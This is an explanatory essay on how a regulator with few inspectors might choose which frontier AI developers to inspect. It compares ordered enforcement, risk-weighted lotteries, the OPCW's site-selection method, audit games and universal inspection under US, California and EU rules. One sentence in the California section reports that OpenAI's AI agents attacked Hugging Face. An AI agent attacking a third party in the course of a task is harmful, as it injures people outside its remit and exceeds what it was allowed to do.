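Suppose two developers must each publish a safety report that costs $2m to prepare. Anyone can see whether a report has appeared. The penalty for not publishing is $3m, but the regulator has only enough lawyers to punish one firm a year. If neither developer publishes and the regulator picks one of them at random, each faces an expected penalty of $1.5m. That is less than the $2m cost of the report, so neither has a reason to comply alone.

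Now the regulator announces that it will always punish developer A before developer B. Developer A is certain to face a $3m penalty if it doesn't publish, so it publishes. Developer B would then be the only violator and just as certain to be punished, so it publishes too, and the regulator punishes nobody. Kleiman made the same argument in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), with two people, a $10 cost of complying and a $15 penalty.

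Kleiman's report *When Brute Force Fails* extends the idea to policing. It recommends concentrating enforcement on particular offences, offenders, times and places, and warning potential offenders directly. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovský, Desai and Loebl, 2023) applies similar reasoning to minor traffic offences. A city with too many offenders to prosecute can process their cases in a publicly known order, which gives them a reason to pay a small fine.

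Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested ordered enforcement on 13,432 people and firms that were late in paying property taxes and charges in Jesús María, a district of Lima. The district knew who owed what, but could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month. In the control group, it followed its usual process of telling everyone at once that they were late, sending legal warnings to most and later seizing money from some, generally those with the largest debts. In the treatment group, the researchers ranked the debtors by how much the district could expect to collect relative to the effort required. The top 400 received a deadline, about six weeks away on average, after which the district would seize the money. The next 400 had twelve weeks. The rest received no deadline, only a reminder of what they owed and a warning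 that they could move up the list. As people paid, others took their places.

Over five months the district collected 9.2 per cent more tax from the treatment group, or 7.5 per cent more after a correction for a few large payments. It made almost the same number of seizures in each group, 533 and 531. Being placed in the top group made people much more likely to pay. Being placed in the second group made them only slightly more likely to pay, and being placed in the third made them slightly less likely.

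People further down the list therefore mostly did not act on the reasoning in the two-developer example. Those in the second and third groups should in theory have foreseen that the people above them would pay and that their own turn would come, but most of the extra payment came from people with a near and definite deadline. The trial also did not compare ordered enforcement with a lottery. The treatment and control groups both faced a form of prioritising, and they differed mainly in that the treatment group knew its priorities and received its threats in small batches.

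Ordered enforcement works in these cases because the authority already knows who has broken the rules and lacks only the capacity to punish them all. An inspector usually has to visit to find out. Suppose that only an inspection can show whether a developer ran a required safety test, and that the regulator can inspect one of two developers. If it announces that it will inspect A first, A will run the test. But the regulator has to use its only inspection to confirm this, so B can skip the test without being caught. If violations were visible without an inspection, A's compliance would leave the regulator free to deal with B.

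Concentrating on A may still be better than drawing lots. If running the test costs $2m and the penalty is $3m, a draw between the two developers deters neither, while a promise to inspect A deters A. If the penalty is $5m, the draw deters both, while the promise still deters only A.

A known order could therefore help an AI regulator enforce duties whose breach is public, such as publishing a safety framework or filing a report on time. It is much less useful for checking what happens inside a developer, unless the regulator has another source of information about the firms it does not visit. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax authority that has such a source. The authority divides taxpayers into three classes according to the data it holds, and can either audit their profits in full or simply verify the data. In one numerical example, auditing only the class with the highest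 return to enforcement left a tax gap of 0.387, compared with 0.407 when the authority spread audits over all three. The authority still verified the data of the other two classes, so they were not free to cheat. This modest gain arises in a version of the model where the return to enforcement rises with profits.

Regulators can also concentrate inspections without choosing targets by risk. Kapon and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that random public crackdowns can be more effective than spreading enforcement thinly. A regulator could choose a group of firms by lot, announce which firms it chose, and inspect all of them.

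### Old scores, missing data and safe firms

Supporters of random selection reply that risk scores go out of date. OSHA's lists used injury rates from two years earlier, and Johnson and colleagues warn in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that a poor past record does not guarantee that a workplace is among the most hazardous today. They propose better predictions rather than random selection. When they trained their models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those from 2007 to 2010, targeting brought similar benefits. Evidently, the relationship between a workplace's characteristics and its injuries changed slowly enough for old data to remain useful. Old data are less likely to remain useful for AI developers, which may replace their models and reorganise their safety teams within a year.

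Past harm can also be a poor guide to future harm. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply, and misses dangerous firms that report their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon may have no accidents on its record, so a score based on past accidents would work worst for the risks that motivate AI inspections.

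Targeting also needs data from places that the score would not have chosen. Johnson and colleagues could estimate where inspections worked best only because OSHA had chosen workplaces partly at random, and the Gujarat researchers used randomly assigned visits to estimate their model. If inspectors visit only high-scoring firms, they cannot discover that a low-scoring firm is dangerous, and each year's results seem to confirm the score. Even OSHA's lottery covered only workplaces with high reported injury rates, so it reveals little about what inspections would have achieved at the rest.

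This argument supports choosing some targets at random, but not all of them. A regulator might need only a modest number of random inspections to keep its risk score reliable, though these are harder to set aside when it can do only three inspections a year.

The last reply is that firms with low scores learn that they are unlikely to be inspected. The evidence for this is mixed. The Lima debtors in the lowest group became slightly less likely to pay, which fits this reply, but workplaces that OSHA did not inspect showed no response to their chance of a visit. This may be because people in Lima received letters about their position, while American employers did not. A firm that knows the formula could also try to lower its score, though Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers had adjusted their reported injuries to stay off OSHA's lists.

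A safe group matters more when its members could do more harm. If the nine low-risk developers in the opening example doubled their expected harm to $8m each because nobody inspected them, the total would rise by $36m. Inspecting the three dangerous developers prevents $60m, so the regulator would still prevent $24m more harm than by doing nothing. That is only $4.5m more than the $19.5m the lottery prevents through its visits alone, and the lottery might also deter some violations.

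### What could rank AI developers today

An AI regulator would have no past inspections or injury records to learn from, so it would have to rank developers using evidence mostly collected for other purposes, such as data on computing power, model evaluations, incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this evidence predicts which developers break safety rules.

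Computing power, the basis of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, is the simplest measure. A developer that trains larger models can probably do more harm if something goes wrong. But computing power is a very poor guide to how carefully a developer tests its models or protects them from theft. Two developers that each used 3 × 10²⁶ operations would receive the same score even if one had skipped every test. The measure is better for estimating how much a violation would matter than for predicting which developers will commit one.

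Evaluations, which test a model's abilities and safeguards, measure danger more directly. Outside testers can put the same questions to every public model and compare the answers, but developers' own results are harder to compare. Outsiders generally cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities does not mean that the developer has done anything wrong, because it may have guarded the model well.

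Incident reports most resemble OSHA's injury records, and they have similar faults. Suppose one developer has 600 million users and reports 30 incidents, while another has 20 million users and reports 4. The first reports more incidents in total, but the second reports four times as many per user. The second might be more dangerous, or it might look harder for problems and report them more honestly. In that case, ranking developers by reported incidents would punish it for finding and disclosing problems.

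OSHA had a partial remedy for misreporting. According to Johnson and colleagues, it regularly audited a random sample of the employers in its injury survey, compared their answers with their internal logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. Those audits found little misreporting. An AI regulator could audit incident reports the same way, but it would first need access to developers' logs.

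Serious incidents are also too rare to rank developers by. If a developer's practices lead to one serious incident a year on average, and incidents occur independently, the developer still has a 5 per cent chance of going three years without one. After three years without an incident, an inspector therefore cannot confidently distinguish that developer from one whose true rate is close to zero.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that the other sources miss, such as a test that managers cancelled or a result they left out of a report. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers are violating a rule, and that insiders complain about 30 per cent of those developers and, mistakenly, about 3 per cent of the others. A complaint then raises the probability of a violation from 10 to 53 per cent, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 7 per cent. A credible complaint is therefore a strong reason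 to inspect a developer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of compliance, especially where employees fear for their jobs or have signed confidentiality agreements.

Combining the four sources into one score might cancel out some of their faults, but with so few developers the regulator would struggle to tell whether the score worked. Suppose that three of the twelve developers are violating the rules and that the regulator inspects the three with the highest scores. Even if the scores were random, inspectors would visit at least one violator 62 per cent of the time, and two or more 13 per cent of the time. Finding two violators in three visits would therefore not prove that the score was useful. To establish that it did better than chance, the regulator would need several years of inspections, including some at developers with low scores. Until then, the regulator could justify sorting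 developers into a few broad tiers and visiting promptly after a credible complaint, but not ranking them from first to twelfth.

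## The case for weighting the lottery by risk

A regulator that can sort AI developers into broad risk tiers, but cannot rank them reliably, can use the tiers to set each developer's odds in an inspection lottery. This compromise between random selection and risk-based targeting gives riskier developers a higher chance of inspection, but the final selection is still random, so no developer can be sure whether it will be inspected.

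### Working out the odds

The odds come from applying the deterrence condition to each target separately. The lowest inspection probability that removes a target's incentive to violate is

p = g / (d · F)

where g is that target's own gain, d the detection probability and F the penalty.

Suppose that developers X, Y and Z would gain $1m, $2m and $4m by skipping a required test. Inspectors find 80 per cent of such violations and the penalty is $10m, so a violator who is inspected can expect to pay $8m. Deterring X therefore requires an inspection probability of 0.125, deterring Y requires 0.25 and deterring Z requires 0.5. These probabilities add up to 0.875, so a regulator that can afford one inspection a year can deter all three. It could put eight tickets in a hat, one for X, two for Y, four for Z and one blank.

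In a uniform draw, each developer would have a 1 in 3 chance of inspection and an expected penalty of $2.67m. That is more than enough to deter X and Y, but Z would still expect to gain $1.33m by violating. To deter Z with equal odds, the regulator would have to raise every developer's chance to 1 in 2, which takes 1.5 inspections a year.

The gain from cheating should be measured relative to the honest alternative, after subtracting the cost of cheating. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives the same threshold for people who fake information to pass a screening, such as loan applicants. In its example, an applicant can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6, overstate income at a cost of 0.3 or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. To deter both kinds of faking, the lender must check asset figures with probability 0.2 and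 income figures, which are harder to fake, with probability 0.15. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator that made test logs harder to falsify could deter developers from falsifying them with fewer inspections.

The formula leaves out the harm a violation would cause. A small chance of inspection is enough to deter a developer with little to gain, even if its violation would be disastrous. Harm matters when the regulator has too few inspections to deter everyone. With one inspection every two years, or 0.5 a year, it could deter either X and Y or only Z, and it should choose whichever option would prevent more harm. But it cannot rely on making the odds proportional to harm. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), which models an AI developer that adapts to an audit, gives an example in which allocating audit effort in proportion to harm is not the best choice.

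Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the formula to an authority that tolerates some cheating. The authority pays claims, such as applications for welfare benefits, and audits each kind with probability (payment − u) / penalty, where u is the profit it leaves to a false claimant. If u is zero, this is the deterrence formula with perfect detection. As u rises, the authority audits less, and it never audits claims that pay less than u, because anyone willing to lie would make a more valuable claim.

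### A minimum chance for every target

Unlike that model, a weighted lottery gives every target some chance of inspection. The authority in the model knows what each false claim is worth, so it can safely ignore those worth little. If a regulator underestimated a developer's gain and gave that developer no chance of inspection, it would neither deter the developer nor discover the mistake.

One way to set the minimum chance of inspection is to choose the smallest violation worth deterring. If the expected penalty for an inspected violator is $8m, a minimum of 0.1 deters any developer that would gain up to $0.8m. Another way is to decide how long a developer may go without a visit. With a 0.1 chance of inspection each year, a developer has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without one, compared with 33 per cent at 0.2.

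The minimum can use up much of a small inspection budget. In the earlier example, a regulator has three inspections a year for twelve developers. Three developers each cause $40m of expected harm, the other nine cause $4m each, and an inspection halves the harm. A minimum of 0.1 uses 1.2 of the three inspections. If the regulator divides the other 1.8 among the three dangerous developers, each of them has a 0.7 chance of inspection, and the lottery prevents $43.8m of harm on average. Always visiting the dangerous three would prevent $60m, and a uniform draw would prevent $19.5m. Raising the minimum to 0.2 would reduce the harm prevented by the weighted lottery to $27.6m.

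A regulator that weights the lottery by risk can still estimate how common violations are, because it knows each developer's chance of selection. It can count a violator that had a 0.1 chance as ten violators, and one that had a 0.7 chance as about 1.4. This removes the bias from inspecting risky developers more often, though with three inspections a year, a single discovery could change the estimate a lot.

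### How the chemical weapons inspectorate chooses plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty banning these weapons, uses a weighted lottery to choose which "other chemical production facilities" to inspect. These plants make organic chemicals for lawful purposes, but some could make ingredients for weapons. According to OPCW (2025), 4,441 of these sites were open to inspection at the end of 2024, and inspectors visited 137 that year, or about 3 per cent.

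The treaty requires the inspectorate to choose these sites at random, but member states also wanted it to focus on the most relevant ones. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes how the lottery combines the two aims.

The inspectorate first gives each site a score, called A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of organic chemical plants on the site. M is 3 for sites that produce between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 for smaller and larger ones. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A reduces the score of a site that inspectors have visited in the past ten years, so a site they visited three years ago keeps 30% of its score. A never-inspected site with one plant, an output of 5,000 tonnes and a G of 7 scores 21, or 147 if the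 plant makes phosphorus chemicals.

Next, the inspectorate reserves some inspections for sites it has visited before. The share was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011 and, according to OPCW slides, 20 per cent in 2015. It then sorts each country's never-inspected sites into thirds by score. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Of the remaining inspections, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C.

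Within each pool, half of a site's chance depends on geography and half on its score. For the geographic half, a country with n sites in the pool has a weight of 1 + (√n)/2, which its sites share equally. A country with 4 sites has a weight of 2 and a country with 100 has a weight of 6, so each site in the first country has about eight times the geographic chance of a site in the second. For the score half, the country's total score replaces n in the formula, and its sites share the resulting weight in proportion to their scores.

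The equal geographic shares give every site a minimum chance of being drawn. Suppose a pool contained only two sites, in the same country, with scores of 147 and 21. The first would be seven times as likely to be drawn as the second if only the scores counted. Including the geographic half makes their chances on each draw 0.69 and 0.31, a ratio of 2.2 to 1.

OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows that the lottery favours relevant sites. Those scoring 100 or more were 22 per cent of all inspectable sites but received 40 per cent of the inspections planned for 2022, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as a lower-scoring site. Nearly all of this difference came from the division into pools. Within pool A the score made little difference, and sites scoring below 10 received 25 per cent of the inspections although they were only 14 per cent of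 the pool. This is probably because a country with few sites has to put some low-scoring ones in its top third, and the geographic weights then favour them. The results are encouraging for an AI regulator that could not produce a detailed score, because sorting sites into three broad tiers was enough to achieve most of the effect.

These figures do not show whether the score identifies violators. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industrial inspections in 2024, and only 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, so the inspectorate has few failures to test its score against. The chance of inspection is also very low, at 3 per cent a year. If an inspection detects a violation with probability 0.8, the penalty would have to be about 40 times the gain to deter one.

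The pools are also emptying, because a site leaves pools A to C after its first inspection. By 2022, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no unvisited sites left. At three inspections a year, a pool of twelve never-inspected AI developers would be empty after four years, so an AI regulator would have to set the odds for repeat visits with more care. The 2011 document describes its method as an interim measure, and Sengupta (2018) notes that the member states had debated random site selection a great deal over the previous decade.

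### Setting the odds by past behaviour

A regulator can also base the odds on its own inspection findings, without estimating each firm's gain. The economist Joseph Greenberg proposed such a scheme for tax audits, with three groups of taxpayers, in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984).

- Group 1 is small, and its members have a reasonable chance of an audit. Auditors move anyone they catch evading to group 2.
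- Group 2 is large, and its members have a small chance of an audit. Auditors return honest members to group 1 and move evaders to group 3.
- The authority audits members of group 3 every year.

Members of group 1 may still evade tax, because they face at worst a fine and a move to group 2. Members of group 2 have much more to lose, since getting caught again would mean an audit every year from then on. If that deters all of them from evading tax, group 3 stays empty.

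Suppose each taxpayer can gain $1,000 by evading, the penalty is $1,250 and audits always detect evasion. A uniform lottery would have to audit 80 per cent of taxpayers a year to deter them. In Greenberg's scheme, suppose the chance of an audit is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The group sizes settle when equal numbers move each way, with 37.5 per cent of taxpayers in group 1. The authority then audits 37.5 per cent of taxpayers a year and 37.5 per cent evade, whereas a uniform lottery with the same number of audits would deter nobody.

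Greenberg showed that the scheme can make evasion as rare as the authority likes without exceeding a given budget. To do this, the authority lowers the chance of an audit in group 2, so that fewer people return to group 1. This works only if taxpayers care enough about the distant future. In the example, the threat deters members of group 2 if they value next year's money 5 per cent less than this year's, but not if they value it 10 per cent less. With an audit chance of 0.02 in group 2, only 4 per cent of taxpayers would evade, but they would have to value next year's money almost exactly as much as this year's.

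An AI regulator could credibly threaten to inspect one or two developers every year. But a developer that expects its next model release to decide its future may not care much about inspections five years away. Another drawback is that an inspector who twice misjudged an honest developer would commit the regulator to inspecting it every year.

Regulators can also set the odds of an audit by comparing firms' reports. A pollution regulator, for example, might be more likely to audit a firm whose reported emissions look low compared with those of similar firms. This gives each firm an extra reason to be honest, because a lower report raises its own chance of an audit. In a laboratory experiment, Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee found that participants disclosed more under a rule of this kind than under random audits. Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan also found more truthful reporting when participants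 competed to avoid audits than when audits were random.

The rule could work less well outside the laboratory. It requires an independent estimate of what each firm should have reported, and it cannot detect underreporting if all firms understate by the same amount. That kind of coordination is easier among a few AI developers than among hundreds of factories. The rule may also affect firms' market decisions, since *Tax Compliance and Firms' Strategic Interdependence* (2006) argues that an audit policy can influence these as well as compliance where firms compete.

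### Airport patrols and audit games

Security games model a defender who has too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who studies the guards' habits before choosing where to strike. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on these models, to place checkpoints on its approach roads, and later to assign dog patrols to terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program works.

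The program's users first specify how much each side would gain or lose from an attack at each place, for several types of attacker, and how likely each type is. The program calculates the odds that serve the police best, assuming attackers will learn those odds, and then draws a schedule. Officers can override the schedule, and the program warns them if a change could weaken it.

Committing to known odds can be an advantage. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, a defender who moves at the same time as the opponent earns 2 points. If the defender instead commits to choosing between two actions with equal probability, the opponent's best reply changes and the defender earns 3.5.

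The police responded very positively after a six-month trial, but their opinion is weak evidence that the patrols deterred anyone. Pita and colleagues note that the schedule makes the best use of the available officers only if the gains and losses in the model are accurate.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (*Audit Games*, 2013) adapt the model to organisations that check their own staff, such as a hospital looking for employees who pry into patients' records. The auditor chooses both the odds of an audit and the punishment, but harsh punishment also harms the organisation, for instance by making staff fearful and less productive. The optimal solution usually gives each record either no chance of an audit or just enough chance to make it no more tempting than the others.

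Suppose one developer might break any one of three rules, with gains of $1m, $2m and $4m, and the regulator can check only one rule every two years, or 0.5 a year. Leaving aside the cost of punishment, the best yearly odds of checking each rule are 0 for the first, 0.125 for the second and 0.375 for the third. The developer then expects to gain $1m whichever rule it breaks. No other way of dividing the same inspections would give it a smaller expected gain.

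Those odds would not deter X, Y and Z, three separate developers with the same gains. Each would still expect to gain $1m, so all three would violate. The regulator would do better to deter X and Y, by inspecting X with probability 0.125 and Y with probability 0.25, and give up on deterring Z. Security games suit cases where one opponent chooses among many targets, so they are a better guide to what an inspector should examine inside a developer than to which developer to visit. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) also allows for auditors who are each qualified to check only some of the targets, which would matter for inspections inside a developer.

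### How accurate the weights must be

The main objection to a weighted lottery is that it requires information that random selection was meant to make unnecessary. Nobody outside a developer knows how much the developer would gain by skipping a test, and the developer has good reason to understate the gain. Supporters reply that rough weights may be enough.

The example of X, Y and Z can test this reply. Suppose the regulator makes one inspection a year and considers three lotteries. A uniform lottery gives each developer a 1/3 chance of inspection. A proportional lottery removes the blank ticket, which raises everyone's chance slightly, to 1/7 for X, 2/7 for Y and 4/7 for Z. A two-tier lottery uses only the judgement that Z has the most to gain, and gives Z a 1/2 chance and the others 1/4 each. The table shows which developers each lottery deters if one of the regulator's estimates is wrong.

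| What is really true | Uniform | Proportional | Two-tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates are right | X, Y | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| X would gain $2m, not $1m | X, Y | Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Y would gain $3m, not $2m | X | X, Z | X, Z |
| Z would gain $5m, not $4m | X, Y | X, Y | X, Y |
| Inspectors find 60 per cent of violations, not 80 | X, Y | none | X |

If the regulator is wrong about one developer's gain, the proportional lottery still deters the other two, and it never deters fewer developers than the uniform lottery. In these examples, the two-tier lottery uses less information than the proportional one but does at least as well, because it gives X twice the chance of inspection implied by the estimate.

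A mistake about the detection probability is much more damaging, because it affects every developer at once. The proportional odds give each developer a chance of inspection only 14 per cent above the minimum needed to deter it, so if inspectors find fewer than 70 per cent of violations, all three developers have a reason to violate. The uniform lottery inspects X and Y more often than necessary when the estimates are right, but the extra inspections help deter them when detection is worse than expected.

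The reply therefore holds for errors about individual developers, but not for a shared error when the budget is tight. Blocki and colleagues observe that the inputs to such models are never known for certain, and an AI regulator would be especially unsure of its detection probability in its first years. It could protect itself by using broad tiers and planning for a detection probability well below its best guess. If it planned for 60 per cent in this example, it would need about 1.2 inspections a year, instead of 0.875, to deter all three developers.

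A regulator could also learn from its own audits how much developers gain by cheating. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate how fast an auditor can learn such gains from scratch. To halve its average loss from choosing the wrong odds, the auditor needs about four times as many rounds of audits if the gains vary smoothly across the population, and about eight times as many if many people have exactly the same gain. A lender that checks thousands of applications could learn quickly at either rate, but a regulator that makes three inspections a year would still be using rough weights long after the developers had changed.

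## The case for inspecting every frontier developer

A regulator needs odds and weights only if it can't inspect every firm. Supporters of universal inspection argue that regulators of frontier AI don't have to leave any firm out, because few companies train the most capable models and each could do enormous harm. ARI, for example, limits its blueprint for federal regulation to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" and would have the government examine every one.

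### What one draw a year would miss

Suppose there are five developers, and a regulator picks one at random each year and keeps all five in the pool. A given developer has a 4 in 5 chance of escaping each draw, so its chance of going three years without a visit is

(4/5)³ ≈ 0.51

Three draws can reach at most three developers, so at least two of the five will go unvisited. Even after five years, the chance that the regulator has visited all five is under 4 per cent. Drawing without replacement would send inspectors to every developer within five years, but a developer picked first in one round and last in the next would go nine years between visits.

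Extra inspections quickly reduce the chance that a given developer goes three years without a visit. That chance falls to 22 per cent with two inspections a year, 6 per cent with three and less than 1 per cent with four. A regulator already making four inspections a year might as well inspect all five developers.

In an industry of thousands of firms, a firm that inspectors miss usually accounts for very little of the total risk. If an industry has only five developers, all about equally dangerous, missing one leaves a fifth of the risk uninspected.

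Inspecting every developer deters violations more than inspecting a random sample if the penalty stays the same. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cap the civil penalty at $1m per violation but count each day as a separate violation. A developer that spent 100 days without running a safety test that its own framework required could owe up to $100m. If an inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding such a violation, the expected penalty is up to $80m when inspectors visit every developer and up to $16m when they visit one in five. A developer that stood to gain $50m by skipping the test would therefore have reason to run it only if inspectors visited every developer.

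If Congress raised the cap on fines to $5m a day, the lottery could deter violations as well as inspecting all five developers would. But a larger fine does little about violations that a developer doesn't know it is committing, such as running a test badly. Inspectors have to visit to find those, which is a better reason than deterrence for inspecting all five.

The cost also looks small next to the possible harm. The bill's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. An audit that costs $1 million, roughly the starting price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second grade, would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an incident by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody has measured whether audits reduce the risk by that much.

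### Laws and bills in force or under debate

Several American measures would require inspections of every developer above a certain size. The EU's AI Act instead lets officials inspect when they see grounds to.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | When inspections happen | Who picks the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | US House bill | Every year | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | US House bill | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Developer, from a pool of licensed bodies |
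| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Every year | Developer |
| California AB 1 | Bill introduced on 7 December | Continuously, by embedded evaluators | State |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | When officials have grounds | EU officials |

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule would cover any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers in the top tier, which starts at $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check developers' safety practices.

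The IVO would have a harder job than the annual auditor, because it would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. With the annual audit, a top-tier developer would face at least three outside reports a year. The Department of Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

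The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register every year or pay $10,000 a day, which would give the regulator a list of whom to inspect. However, Commerce could raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them. ARI warns that more efficient methods may let developers match today's best models with less computing power, and wants the regulator to adjust its threshold as that happens. Under the bill, a developer that reached the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would escape inspection.

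The bill dates from July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Illinois already requires frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, its law also covers auditors' access to information and the publication of their results. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

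California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring developers to use them. Its 2025 law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

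Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from auditing AI. AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

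Universal inspection came closer in November, when California published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would put state-assigned evaluators inside every large frontier developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100m a year on frontier AI research and development. The summary does not explain how the state would match evaluators to developers.

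Bauer-Kahan argues that California cannot rely on developers to report their own failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. AB 1 would cut this to 24 hours and cover more kinds of incident. Faster reports would help a regulator that inspects only when something goes wrong, but the regulator would still depend on developers to notice the problem.

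AB 1 could make universal inspection harder by covering more developers. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in it, notes that it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The bill's spending test would keep embedded evaluators out of smaller companies, but its threshold is also lower than the federal one, which works out at about $333m a year.

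Federal law could also override the state's plans. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

### How the EU chooses a model to evaluate

The EU has no inspection schedule for general-purpose AI models. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, to evaluate a model if the information it has already demanded is not enough to judge whether the developer complies. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

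The developer always gets some warning. A request for access must state its reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing, and the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's safeguards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, adds detail on how evaluations work but does not fix a notice period. The European Commission sets a deadline in each case, and the developer can ask for more time.

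The Commission can demand as much access for evaluators as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The developer would then know that an evaluation was coming but not necessarily which tests the evaluators ran, so it would find the next evaluation harder to prepare for.

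The Commission's officials choose which developers to evaluate by judging risk, so their choices have the weakness that supporters of random selection criticise. A developer that answers information requests well and prompts no alert may never face an evaluation. Even a late evaluation could lead to a fine, because the Commission can impose one up to five years after a violation ends. Each request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

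None of these measures appears to select anything at random. The FRONTIER Act's sections on audits and verification, Article 92, the implementing regulation and ARI's blueprint contain no lottery, and the published summaries of the Illinois and California measures do not mention one. The American measures do not need one because they cover every developer. The EU's rules, however, leave the AI Office some choice about whom to investigate. Article 92 does not strictly require an alert before the office investigates a risk to the EU, so the office could perhaps evaluate the riskiest class of models in random order. It would still have to give each developer a reason, and it is unclear whether a court would accept random selection as one.

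### Auditors that developers choose

Governments can afford to have every developer inspected partly because the developers would pay. Three outside reports at $1m each would cost a company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier about 0.09 per cent of its average yearly spending on AI development. Cost is therefore a weak objection to inspecting the largest developers, but auditors paid by the companies they inspect have a reason to please them.

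In the CalMatters article *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Khari Johnson writes that AI evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them, and lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is trying to solve. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

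Suppose an IVO earns $1m a year from each of five developers and expects to lose any client about which it reports a serious failing. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $5m. The IVO would therefore make more money by staying silent unless the chance of losing its licence was at least 20 per cent. If the government rechecked reports at random and caught 80 per cent of the omissions in them, it would have to recheck a quarter of all reports to reach that level. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order a fresh assessment of a top-tier developer to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would probably allow random rechecks, but the bill's audit provisions don't require them.

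The bill has other safeguards, but none of them stops a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. A developer and its annual auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. An IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, but the annual auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and pass it on.

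The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more organisations to enter a risky new business. ARI accepts limited protection while the government examines the same developers itself, but opposes it once public safety depends on the IVOs' work.

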